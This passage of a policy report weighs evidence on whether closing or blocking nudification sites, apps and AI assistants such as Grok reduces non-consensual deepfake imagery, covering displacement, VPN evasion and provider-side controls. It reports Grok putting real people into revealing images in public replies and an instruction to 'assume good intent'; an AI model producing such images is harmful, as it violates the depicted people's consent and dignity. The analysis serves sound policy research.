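The app stores also have a financial interest in not acting. Apple and Google take up to 30% of what customers pay inside apps, or at most about $1.2 billion of the October apps' revenue. Most of that revenue presumably came from people doing nothing wrong, so the stores would lose much more by removing a popular photo editor than by removing a dedicated nudification app. Requiring a filter would cost them less than either a ban or a scandal, and is probably the measure they are most likely to enforce.

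### What remains after removal

The Tech Transparency Project found in October that some apps kept working after the stores removed them. Whether anyone else can stop them depends partly on where the apps process pictures. Daffalla and colleagues report that, of the face-swap apps whose privacy policies mentioned face data, 81 processed pictures on a remote server and 17 on the phone. A company that hosts one of those servers could disable every installed copy of the app by shutting the server down.

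App stores also don't control websites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 sites that let people upload a photo of a real person and get back a nude picture or video. Together, the sites had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. The institute found them through ordinary search engines and expects that there are many more. Nobody knows what share of abusive images people make on websites rather than in apps, so we can't calculate how much perfect enforcement in the stores would cover.

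Advertising platforms have some influence over the websites, but perhaps not much. At the ten most popular sites, display adverts supplied 2.7% of visits, social media 3.6%, links from other sites 16% and search engines 25%. Another 52% of visits were direct, which usually means that people typed the address or had saved it. Some of these people must have first found the site through an advert, so adverts matter more than their share of visits suggests. But removing the adverts now would not stop people who already know the address.

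## Do people stop when a site is blocked or closed?

When a site closes, even people who know its address have to find another or stop. The best-studied closure is MrDeepfakes, the deepfake video site that opened a week after Reddit's ban in 2018. Its operators shut it on 5 May 2025, announcing that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn for good. On 28 April, the House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent.

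If closures and laws made people stop, activity on other sites should have fallen or stayed level. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tested this on three such sites between November 2024 and September 2025. They studied the message board 4chan and two sites they call Website A and Website B, because naming those two could bring them visitors.

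### How the researchers estimated what would have happened anyway

Posting on such sites goes up and down for many reasons, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore used synthetic control. They combined each site's ordinary pornography sections into the weighted mix that best matched the deepfake section's weekly figures before the House vote. The mix's figures after the vote estimate what the deepfake section's figures would have been without the law or the closure.

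Suppose a deepfake section gets about 100 posts a week, and the average of two ordinary sections has closely matched its weekly count for six months. After the vote, the average rises to 110 posts and the deepfake section to 160. The deepfake section would probably have reached 110 without the vote, so the vote's estimated effect is 50 extra posts a week.

To judge whether a gap was unusual, the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section, as if the events had affected that one. For every section they worked out:

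**divergence ratio = average squared gap after the vote / average squared gap before it**

A high ratio means a section matched its mix well and then departed from it. If the deepfake section has the highest ratio of 27 sections, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 27, or 0.037. The probability can't be lower than one divided by the number of sections, so the test can't produce strong evidence on a site with few sections.

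### What happened on the three sites

| Section | What the researchers counted | Average weekly difference from the mix | Rank of its ratio | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active posters | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active posters | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
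| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

A newly active poster is someone who had not posted for two months. The rise on Website A was large, since its deepfake section averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week over the whole study.

Website B is harder to interpret. Its "Fakes" section grew about as fast as its mix, and the fall in "Celebrities" could be due to chance. Users choose the labels themselves, and the researchers can't rule out that some had started avoiding "Celebrities" or "Fakes". If those users chose "AI-generated" instead, that section would grow without anyone posting more pictures. The "AI-generated" label also covers anything made with AI, presumably including pictures of people who don't exist. Posts in that section dipped slightly after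 the vote and didn't rise sharply until mid-June, which is late for a reaction to events in April and May.

The researchers studied a 4chan board where people ask others for sexual material. They read the text of 1,000 opening posts and classed 86% as requests for fake explicit images, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates. The increase in posts was the largest of the three, but the statistical evidence for it is the weakest. With only ten boards to compare, the test could not give a probability below 0.100, so the researchers count that result as significant. An incident also took 4chan offline from 14 April until 25 April, three days before the vote. The comparison partly accounts for this because all the boards went down together, but some may have recovered faster than others.

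Website A has a different timing problem, because its deepfake section began to diverge from the mix in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Users may have anticipated the law. A British deadline may also have contributed, since websites had until 16 March to assess their risk of hosting illegal content under the Online Safety Act. When the researchers moved the start of the comparison back to that date, the average gap hardly changed (763 posts a week instead of 737), but the divergence ratio rose from 79 to 635. The increase is therefore real, but the House vote can't have started it.

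### Did MrDeepfakes' users move?

The vote and the closure came a week apart, and the researchers treat them as one event because weekly counts can't separate their effects. Those effects could easily have been opposite. If the law deterred some people while the closure sent others to new sites, the data would show only the net change.

AI itself is another possible cause. The sections under study all contained AI-made pictures or requests for them, and the comparison sections mostly didn't. If image tools improved or became more popular that spring, the deepfake sections would have outgrown ordinary pornography even without a law or closure. Synthetic control can't remove an influence that affects only the sections under study.

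Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the events mainly displaced activity from one site to another. But MrDeepfakes seems too small to account for the increase. Earlier researchers counted 48,734 posts there by 1,880 people, or about 130 posts a week over its seven years. Website A alone gained more than five times that. A post on MrDeepfakes was often a full video, so the counts aren't directly comparable, and people who had only watched there may have started to post elsewhere. Still, most of the new posts can't have come from MrDeepfakes' contributors posting at their old pace. The study also didn't follow any individual from one site to another.

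So the data are good evidence that deepfake posting didn't fall on these sites, but they don't reliably show how many people moved. The study also ended before the law was fully in force. The duty to remove reported images began eight months later, in May 2026, and the researchers saw no sign of anyone taking images down during the study.

### One blocked site or fifty-three

Blocks have reduced use in other fields, most clearly in British film piracy. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) examines three rounds of court orders that required the six largest internet providers, with 98% of the market, to block piracy sites. The data came from a company that tracks the browsing of paid volunteers. Nearly everyone in the country faced the same block, so the researchers compared people by how often they had used the blocked sites beforehand.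 If a block changes behaviour, heavy users should change more than light users.

| Round | Sites blocked | Visits to blocked sites | Visits to other piracy sites | Affected users' visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | Down 80–95% | Up at sites of the same type | No lasting change |
| November 2013 | 19 | Down 80–90% | Down at file-storage sites, but not at sites like The Pirate Bay | Up about 8% |
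| November 2014 | 53 | Down 88% | Down | Up 7–12% |

After the single block, people used other piracy sites or got around the block. After the larger rounds, some gave up and watched legally. Danaher and colleagues attribute this to the effort of finding another working site that won't infect the computer and learning to use it. People probably know a second site, but they may not know one that still works after dozens are blocked.

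The 2013 results support this explanation. Fear of the law should have reduced every kind of piracy, but visits fell only at the file-storage sites. Those sites are hard to search, and people had been reaching them through link sites that the courts then blocked.

The size of the fall in piracy is less certain. In *Website Blocking Revisited*, Smith, one of the researchers, reported a 22% fall among users affected by the 2014 blocks. The published paper makes no claim about the size of the fall at unblocked sites, because heavy users' visits there were already declining. People selected for heavy use in one period also tend to use less in the next, with or without a block. This tendency can't be the whole explanation, since the same method found a rise in 2012.

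Two other points make the study less reassuring. Netflix had arrived in Britain only in January 2012, so the later blocks may have worked better partly because people had more to switch to. And the researchers followed users for just three months after each round, long enough to see them give up but perhaps not long enough to see them come back. (The research centre behind the study receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade body, though the researchers say they worked without oversight.)

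The closure of MrDeepfakes was more like the 2012 block than the later ones, because it left many other sites open. But closing dozens of nudification sites at once might not repeat the British success, because a person who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful alternative, as users of piracy sites had with Netflix. He either stops or finds another tool, which could now be a general assistant.

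Danaher and colleagues also distinguish between removing stored films and removing links to them. Studios' digital revenue rose by 6.5–8.5% after the closure of Megaupload, which stored vast numbers of pirated files. After the closure of Kino.to, a German site that mostly linked to films stored elsewhere, new link sites replaced it. Closing MrDeepfakes took down a stored collection that others would need time to rebuild. Nudification sites generate images on request, so closing one doesn't remove the model, and a new site can start without an existing collection.

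### Where a hundred hours went

American age-verification laws provide the best estimate of how many people stop when a site is blocked. Since 2023, twenty-five states have required pornography sites to check that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest of these sites, blocked everyone in nearly all of those states, while several competitors ignored the laws.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed the browsing of a changing panel of about 550,000 American internet users. They compared people in states where Pornhub had just shut with people in states where it was still open. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular pornography sites:

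- about 50 had been on sites that never restricted access, and stayed there;
- about 30 continued on restricted sites, probably through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location;
- about 10 moved from restricted to unrestricted sites;
- about 10 stopped.

These figures fit a formula in which the reduction in use equals coverage multiplied by the share of use that isn't displaced. The average device spent 4.68 minutes a week on these sites, 2.39 of them on restricted ones, so coverage was 51%. Displacement was about 79%, mostly through VPNs. Multiplying 51% by the remaining 21% gives a reduction of about 11%, close to the measured 10%.

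If all 25 sites had complied, people who moved to an unrestricted site would have had fewer places to go. If all those people had stopped instead, and VPN use had kept its 59% share, the reduction would have been 41%, about four times the actual figure. That is an upper limit, because some would have turned to smaller sites or VPNs, but it shows why blocking many sites together can achieve much more than blocking one.

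Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from the time that people in blocked states still spent on restricted sites. The panel excludes children and private browsing, and 87% of its devices were desktop computers. Young adults aged 18 to 24 stopped less often than people aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more. But on desktop computers, use of the restricted sites fell more in households with children than without, so the study doesn't establish how teenagers responded.

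Google search data supports the same conclusion. In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) also used synthetic control, building the comparison from states without such laws. Three months after the laws took effect, searches for the main site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for a large site that didn't comply had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. The rises can't be subtracted from the fall, because each percentage has a different starting number. Brown and colleagues also point out that Google infers a person's state from their internet connection, so someone using a VPN may seem to have left the state. Some of the 51% fall may therefore come from people who still searched for the site but used a VPN.

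People can use a VPN to get around a block that applies only in certain places, but not to reach a site that has gone offline everywhere. Closing a site should therefore lead to less displacement than blocking it, provided the operator doesn't reopen it.

### Cutting off hosts, sign-in services and payments

Blocking 53 piracy sites required a court order and action by six internet providers. Nudification sites share suppliers, so it might be possible to act against many of them at once through those suppliers. Indicator's 2025 review of 85 nudification sites, led by Santiago Lakatos, found that 62 apparently used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery (servers that speed up a site and shield it from attack), and 53 of the sites let users sign in with Google. Some also took card payments through companies such as PayPal and Coinbase, either directly or through an intermediary.

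Two companies could therefore disrupt almost three-quarters of the sites in the sample. But that figure doesn't account for how much each site is used, and sites depend on some services more than others. A site that loses its host goes offline until it finds another, while a site that loses Google's sign-in can keep running with the less convenient option of asking customers for an email address and a password.

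MrDeepfakes is the strongest example in favour of this approach, because losing one supplier was enough to close it. Its operators didn't name the supplier. NPR suggested a connection with the new law, but nobody has confirmed one. Website A shows how an operator can make closure much harder. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that its mirror sites used several domain registrars and a changing set of network providers. They found no formal way to ask the site to remove an image.

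It isn't always obvious which companies can block payments to nudification services. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports that many nudification sites display payment companies' logos to win customers' trust, but often route the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries. A card company that searched for its own logo would find sites that don't use its network, and might miss the intermediary that does. Some sites and most of the Telegram bots that make these pictures also accept Telegram's own currency, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores, so both companies could restrict some payments even to services that aren't in their stores.

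Operators have also prepared for losing a site. Patane's 2026 report for the analysis firm Graphika, *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, found that they regularly run several domains for one service. In one case, 20 Facebook pages advertised ten domains with slightly different spellings, all leading to pages with the same design. Many services also pay outsiders a commission for each customer they bring in. One claims to have paid $2.6 million in commissions, which Graphika couldn't verify. These outsiders have a reason to send people to whichever address still works, so customers may not have to search for a replacement. In the British piracy study, people probably gave up because they had to search.

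A supplier that removes one domain at a time has much the same limits as a blocklist, and would do better to target operators. Connected operators run many of these sites on shared hosting, so a host that traced the accounts behind one domain could also remove the others. No study has yet measured how total use changes when several large suppliers do this together.

### What San Francisco's suit closed

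San Francisco's original lawsuit targeted 16 of the most visited websites for making deepfake pornography. The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn* reports that they received 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. By June 2025, ten were "offline or no longer accessible in California", according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). One company, which had run two sites, agreed to pay $100,000 and never to operate another. Some domain registrars and registries, which sell and administer web addresses, helped take sites down. By February 2026, one more site had closed, bringing the total to 11.

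A site that is "no longer accessible in California" may be offline, which means it has lost all its customers, at least for a while. But it may only be turning Californians away, who can use a VPN to reach it, and it can keep the rest of its customers.

Indicator reported that ten of the top sites it tracks had more than 10 million combined visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months before. One prominent service had 1.98 million, over twice its monthly average for the previous winter and spring. That site gained about a million visits while all ten together gained roughly 400,000, so the other nine combined probably lost visits.

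The earlier figure of 33 million and the later 10 million don't show that traffic fell by two-thirds, because the first covers 16 sites and the second covers ten, and Indicator doesn't say that its ten were among the sites San Francisco sued. The 4% rise could hide a fall in total traffic if Indicator followed the same ten sites throughout, because it would then have left out any that closed. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's larger monthly total can't be compared with these figures, because it covers 181 sites and counts visitors, not visits. Measuring the suit's effect would require adding up visits to every known site each month, including the closed ones and their replacements.

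Other authorities have since seized domains. *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (TechSpot, 2026) describes a federal operation, and in September 2026 Manhattan prosecutors seized the domains of 12 sites that sold fake sexual images of about 1,200 people. *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reports that the case began with a single complaint and that prosecutors had not charged anyone. The sites' names openly described what they sold, so they were well suited to a blocklist. District Attorney Alvin Bragg acknowledged that many other sites were still operating and said he was interested in the people who host the content.

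### How teenagers reach the tools

Closures may affect teenagers differently, because they can learn about these tools from one another. In a George Mason University survey of 557 American teenagers, more than half said they had used a nudification tool to make at least one picture of themselves or someone else, and more than a third said they had been victims, according to the Daily Herald's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, Report Says*. Chad Steel, who led the survey, said many teenagers already know how to reach the tools through messaging apps or directly on their websites, so he expects action by social networks and app stores to have limited effect.

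Those shares are surprisingly high. In his interview with San Francisco's city attorney, Mantzarlis mentioned surveys in which about 6% of American teenagers said someone had targeted them. Chance can't explain a gap that wide, because with 557 people chosen at random it would move a result by only about four percentage points in either direction. The George Mason researchers may have used a broader definition or recruited teenagers who were unusually likely to have come across the tools. The Daily Herald doesn't describe how the researchers recruited participants, so readers can't assume the figures apply to American teenagers in general. The share who had made a picture also includes teenagers who altered only photos of themselves.

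Steel's point about access doesn't depend on the exact percentages, and it fits the high share of direct visits to the leading sites. But the Institute for Strategic Dialogue also traced more than 5.7 million visits to mainstream social networks, including 1.82 million to YouTube and 1.3 million to X. If many teenagers do go straight to a site, closing it would disrupt them more than removing an advert or an app would, at least until someone shares another address in a group chat.

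### Posts, visits and harm

| Source | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro | Posts and newly active posters | People who only look; pictures that people keep or send privately |
| Danaher and colleagues | Visits to piracy, VPN and streaming sites | What visitors watched or downloaded |
| Brown and colleagues | Minutes on pornography sites | Private browsing; children |
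| Lang and colleagues | Google searches | Visits by people who already know the address |
| Indicator | Visits to nudification sites | Whether the visitor made a picture |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | Visitors to nudification sites | Whether the visitor made a picture |

Only the study of the three forums measures the sharing of fake sexual images, and it counts posts, which are a crude measure. A post on Website B may contain a few pictures or thousands, and one on 4chan may be only a line of text. A post may also repeat a picture that has circulated for years. Visits are an even worse measure of harm, because one visitor may leave a nudification site as soon as payment is required while another makes dozens of pictures.

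The same picture can also do very different amounts of harm. A fake nude that a boy keeps on his phone doesn't appear in the posting data. If he sends it round his school, it can do lasting damage without reaching a forum. Closing a site can help particular people even if total activity doesn't fall. The 1,200 people whose images were for sale on the sites seized in Manhattan are probably better off without those sites.

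In a 2022 study cited by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, Zeng, Danaher and Smith tried to measure harm more directly after two large American sites for sex advertising shut in 2018. They found no apparent change in prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, advertising and visits had grown on sites outside American jurisdiction. A similar study of nudification would compare reports to schools, police and victims' helplines before and after a closure. It would have to allow for victims who never find out that a picture exists, and for publicity about the closure, which might lead more people to come forward.

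## What happens when a general assistant is itself blocked

Blocking a general assistant such as Grok, unlike closing a dedicated site, also prevents a great deal of harmless use. The Delft researchers' data allow a rough estimate of this loss.

### The cost of blocking Grok

Fontana and colleagues confirmed abuse in 1,526 of 2,039,067 public conversations, or one in 1,336. A block on Grok would therefore have stopped 1,335 other conversations for each abusive one. Many of those were probably ordinary. Fontana and colleagues cite Mei and colleagues (2026), who studied 41,000 public exchanges with Grok and found that people mostly used it to look for information, check facts and debate.

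The figure of 1,335 is not exact. The researchers checked only conversations in which Grok had made an image, so some of the others may have been harmful in ways they weren't looking for. They couldn't retrieve the pictures from 1,436 conversations, though even if all of those were abusive, the rate would be only one in 688. The data leave out private chats, which may contain more abuse or less.

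Timing matters much more, because the study began after X's January restrictions. Bouchaud's figures for the week around New Year (at least a quarter of mentions asking for an image, and 53% of images showing people in minimal attire) imply that roughly one mention in eight produced such a picture, if Grok granted most requests. A block would have stopped about seven other conversations for each of these pictures. Not all of the pictures were abusive, so the number per abusive image was higher than seven. Still, a government that blocked Grok in early January stopped far fewer other conversations per abusive image than one that blocked it in March would have.

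A narrower measure interferes less with other uses. In the Delft data, switching off only Grok's image-making would have stopped about 32 other conversations for each abusive one, while refusing only the requests that the researchers' model flagged would have stopped 0.7. But a network operator can't take either measure, and without X's help it can't stop Grok's public replies unless it blocks X too.

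### Three national blocks

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, the first time a state had acted directly against it, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies. Malaysia had followed by 12 January, when *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reported both blocks. The Philippines acted later that week. RSIS also lists Britain among the countries that banned Grok, but *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (AFP, via SpaceDaily, 2026) mentions only that Britain promised to keep up the pressure.

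| Country | Block began | Access restored | What ended the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February, conditionally | A written commitment from X |
| Malaysia | By 12 January | By 25 January | The government confirmed that extra safety measures were in place |
| Philippines | Week of 12 January | End of ban announced 21 January | xAI agreed to change the tool for the local market |

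The Indonesian date comes from an official quoted in RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reports that all three countries had restored access by 25 January, which seems to be wrong for Indonesia.

The governments blocked Grok but not X, so they depended on X to keep Grok's public replies from local users. Users could also try a VPN, as visitors to blocked pornography sites did. There seem to be no published counts of how many people in the three countries tried one, so the extent of displacement is unknown.

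A national block also can't protect people from pictures made of them abroad. Indonesia's block could stop people in Indonesia from using Grok, but it couldn't stop a user in another country from undressing an Indonesian woman in a picture and posting the result. X's promise had the same gap. X said it would prevent users from making pictures of people in bikinis or underwear in places where such pictures are illegal, so the protection depended on where the user was, not where the victim lived.

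The governments got commitments, but it is hard to tell how much the blocks contributed. X had limited the image tool to paying subscribers on 9 January, a day before Indonesia acted. It promised location-based restrictions after California's attorney general and several other countries had opened investigations. The Philippine agreement is the concession most likely to have been won by a ban, because xAI agreed to eliminate the tool's ability to make "pornographic content" specifically for that market. But X had announced the location-based restrictions the week before, so the agreement may have added little.

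It is also unclear whether the commitments held. The Delft researchers were still finding abuse in February and March, after all three blocks had ended, but they didn't break their results down by country. Indonesia said it would keep verifying X's measures and, as Marketing-Interactive reports, would reimpose the ban if it found violations. That threat may matter more than the original three-week ban did, provided someone is checking X's compliance.

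### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy complaints, chiefly that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The ban offers some evidence of what people lose when an assistant is blocked and how they respond, but because it didn't target abuse, it can't show whether blocking an assistant reduces abuse.

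Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, examined more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They found that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the block and then recovered.

The paper that replaced it, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), reached quite a different conclusion using a larger sample of more than 36,000 users. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether each person had produced any output on a given day, such as submitting code or closing a reported problem, and compared the change in Italy after the ban with the change in Austria, France and Spain. Among less experienced users, defined as those with accounts dating from 2017 or later, the chance of any output was 2.4 percentage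 points higher than the comparison predicted, a rise of about 10%. Experienced users' overall output didn't change measurably, though over a slightly longer period they became about a fifth less likely to close a reported problem on a given day.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down with faulty code. But beginners in Italy were hardly more active during the ban than before it. Their chance of producing something rose by about half a percentage point, while the chance for beginners in the other three countries fell by nearly two points. The first two working days of the ban were the Monday and Tuesday of Holy Week, when many people in Spain and Austria take time off. The researchers consider a seasonal explanation unlikely, citing a similar test on activities coders don't use ChatGPT for, such as creating a wiki page. Those activities are presumably much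 rarer than submitting code, so the test might miss a holiday effect.

The later paper also reports that its software release results confirm the earlier ones, which suggests that the 50% fall was in finished releases, not coding in general. Neither version supports a confident claim that the ban badly damaged Italian programmers' work or that it helped them.

The evidence on evasion is clearer. Google searches for VPNs and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address, both jumped in Italy in the days after the ban. The researchers had no daily figures for actual VPN use, so they can't say what share of ChatGPT's users got round the ban. They point out that many employers forbid such tools on work devices. A block may therefore work better in an office than at home, where people are more likely to try to make abusive pictures.

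Fortune (2023) reported on 28 April that ChatGPT was available again, after OpenAI met a set of conditions ahead of the regulator's 30 April deadline. This is a clearer example of a block getting a provider to act than anything from the Grok episode, because OpenAI was responding to one regulator's list of demands.

### Schools, universities and essay sellers

New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks and devices in January 2023 over concerns about its effect on learning and the safety and accuracy of its answers. Pupils could still use it at home or on a phone using mobile data. The schools chancellor, David Banks, reversed the policy that May and wrote that, in their initial fear, the schools had overlooked how the technology could help pupils and teachers. The block was easy to carry out, but it mainly removed the chatbot from where teachers could supervise its use.

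Australia blocks another kind of cheating service. Since 2020 it has been illegal there to provide or advertise commercial academic cheating, in which a student pays someone to write an essay or sit an exam. The higher education regulator, TEQSA, agreed a procedure with the telecommunications industry for blocking the sellers' websites. The first 40 blocked sites had received a combined total of about 450,000 visits a month from Australia. TEQSA's *Websites blocked to protect students and academic integrity* gives the total number of blocked sites as 475. TEQSA chose some of the most visited sites first, so the sites it added later probably had much less traffic each.

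Blocklists suit these sites well because few people have an innocent reason to visit a site that sells essays. There are also signs that the first blocks worked. *Govt blocks websites*, a short news item on the programme, reports that Australian traffic to cheating sites halved between September and November 2022 compared with the same months of 2021. ChatGPT came out on the last day of that period, so it can't explain the fall. The blocks, which had begun in August, are a plausible cause. But Sydney and Melbourne had spent much of the spring of 2021 in lockdown, and students' return to campus may also have reduced demand.

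The sellers are still operating. TEQSA's *Sector alert* (2026), issued in February, describes accounts of sellers approaching students on campus to collect their contact details. Some reportedly threaten to blackmail former customers unless they recruit others. TEQSA had already warned in 2024 about sellers using email and class groups in messaging apps. A domain block can't stop any of these approaches. The sellers may have adopted them because of the blocks, because free chatbots had taken some of their customers, or because these methods work.

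A student can get an essay from an assistant that the university pays for. In September 2026, UNSW Sydney began extending ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for education, to 80,000 students and staff, after a trial with 10,000 staff. *OpenAI & UNSW Sydney launch ChatGPT Edu for 80,000* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls it the company's largest such deployment in Asia-Pacific. These figures don't show how many people use the chatbot to cheat, or how many students have switched to chatbots from essay sellers.

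UNSW's rules show why a blocklist would be of little use here. According to iTnews' *UNSW reveals new measures to deal with AI cheating*, the university will divide assessments into those where students "can", "can't" or "must" use AI. The same request to the same assistant may therefore be cheating in one assessment and required in another, so a filter that matches only the assistant's name can't apply the rules.

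The university also says it won't rely on AI detectors or watermarks alone to decide whether a student has cheated, and will use them to support teachers' judgement. ChatGPT Edu's administrative controls give the university some influence over the accounts it provides, but none over a student's personal account with another company. Sources told iTnews that OpenAI is also working on ways to detect students trying to take shortcuts and steer them back towards learning. For work where AI is forbidden, however, a supervised exam is still the more dependable safeguard.

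### Civil liberties and the case for a short block

A broad block restricts people who have done nothing wrong. The UN Human Rights Committee monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, to which Indonesia and the Philippines are both parties. In its General Comment No. 34 (2011), the committee said that restrictions on websites should generally target specific content, and that generic bans on particular sites are incompatible with the treaty's protection of free expression. A ban on Grok is hard to reconcile with this standard if the company could switch off the image tool and leave the rest running.

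A government could also use the same power for worse reasons. Kreitmeir and Raschky list China, Iran, North Korea and Russia among the countries where ChatGPT isn't available. Grok is also a source of political information, reliable or not. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), cited by Fontana and colleagues, analysed 1.6 million fact-checking requests to Grok and another assistant, Perplexity, and found that most concerned politics. Blocking Grok over sexual images therefore also stops people from asking it political questions, including questions about the government that blocked it.

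Defenders of a short block can reply that its purpose is to make the provider act. The harmless use is lost only while the block lasts, but a better safeguard can go on preventing abuse for much longer. If *R* is the number of other conversations lost for each abusive one during the block, *D* is the block's length in days, and the provider's changes then reduce abuse by a fraction *s* for *T* days, the cost becomes:

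**other conversations lost per abusive one prevented = *R* × *D* / (*D* + *sT*)**

If *R* is 1,335 and a 22-day block leads to changes that halve abuse for a year, the number of other conversations lost for each abusive one prevented drops to about 144. With a seven-day block, it would be about 49. This assumes that use would otherwise have stayed steady and that nobody gets round the block.

The result depends on whether the block caused the changes. If the provider would have made them anyway, *s* is zero and the cost goes back to 1,335. In Italy, there is a good case that the regulator caused them. With Grok, several governments were applying pressure at the same time, and nobody can say how long X would have waited to act without the bans.

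The argument that blocking gives a government leverage also supports making a threat first, as Apple reportedly did with Grok. A regulator that can fine a provider can likewise set a deadline while the service stays up. If the provider ignores the deadline, a block becomes easier to justify, especially during a surge like the one in early January, when each day of delay meant many more victims. The government would still need to publish the conditions for lifting the block and test whether the provider had met them, since a provider can easily give a written promise to avoid losing a whole country's users.

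## Can the company running an assistant prevent the abuse?

The governments that blocked Grok were trying to make X use controls that only the company has. A provider trains the model, receives each request and its photograph, has the finished picture before the user does, and knows which account asked for it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to ban systems that make intimate images without consent. Its preamble suggests many safeguards that use a provider's access, from cleaning the training data to acting on complaints.

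### What each control has to work with

| Control | What the provider can use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the training data | The pictures from which the model learns | The model may still be able to make what the developer removed |
| Refusal training and standing instructions | The request and any attached photo | The model refuses only what the company has decided it should |
| Check on the uploaded photo | Signs of a real person, a child or nudity | A photo doesn't show whether the person consented |
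| Check on the finished picture | What the model actually produced | The provider still has to decide which pictures to forbid |
| Check across the conversation | Earlier requests and edits | More checks mean more false alarms |
| Account limits | Past requests and payment details | A suspended user can open another account |
| Removing the feature | Nothing about the individual request | Everyone loses the harmless uses |

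Filtering the training data is the earliest control and one of the less reliable ones. Ding and colleagues note that researchers have found pornography, non-consensual intimate images and known child sexual abuse material in large image collections used to train general models. Removing this material is worthwhile in itself, but some models could still generate child sexual abuse material after developers had filtered their data, presumably because a model can combine things it learned separately from harmless images.

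How much abuse refusal training prevents depends on what the company trains the model to refuse. In January, Grok typically refused to make nude pictures but agreed to put people in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Much of the abuse on X was therefore within Grok's rules, and only some of it happened because the model failed to follow them.

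A company can also change a model's behaviour through the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with each request. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, cites the instructions xAI published for Grok. In them, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. Rewriting these instructions takes far less time than retraining a model, so a provider can start there if it wants to react to a surge in abuse within hours. It can't rely on them alone, since models don't always follow their instructions.

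Checks on the photo and the result don't depend on the model's own behaviour. In OpenAI's tests, checking the finished picture caught violations that the text check had missed. Checking the whole conversation can also catch the gradual edits that the Delft researchers found, in which a series of innocent-looking requests leads to an abusive picture. Only the provider has the whole sequence, unless the exchange is public.

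Suspending accounts could prevent much of the repeat abuse. The Delft researchers traced their 1,526 confirmed cases to 839 users. If X had caught each user's first case in the data and suspended the account immediately, it would have prevented the other 687, or 45%. The true figure could be higher, since the researchers had only a sample and probably missed many users' other requests. It would be lower if suspended users opened new accounts. The 839 first cases would still have happened, so suspensions can only supplement a check on the picture.

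X could also have let Grok keep editing photos but stopped it from posting the results in public replies. Users would then have had to publish the pictures themselves, as they do with other assistants. They could still have made fakes, but a single reply would no longer have both created the fake and shown it to the victim's followers.

Providers have less information when requests arrive through a front-end app, because the account belongs to the app's developer and thousands of people may look like one customer. The developer whose app had used Grok to produce a topless picture told the Tech Transparency Project that he had "tightened the moderation settings". Whether xAI let its business customers choose how strictly to filter pictures or the filter belonged to the app, xAI had no effective limit that applied to every customer.

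### Grok after the restrictions

X introduced its restrictions in stages, and different groups then tested different parts of the service.

| When in 2026 | Part of the service | Restriction or finding |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Replies on X | X limited image-making to paying subscribers |
| Week of 12 January | Replies on X | X banned all users, paying or not, from editing real people into revealing clothing, and said Grok would not generate such pictures from scratch where they are illegal |
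| 13–14 January | Replies on X | AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in fewer than 10% of images, down from about half at New Year |
| By 20 January | Grok's website and app | AI Forensics reported that both could still produce full nudity and sexual acts |
| 19 February–27 March | Replies on X | The Delft researchers confirmed abuse in about 3% of conversations with an image |
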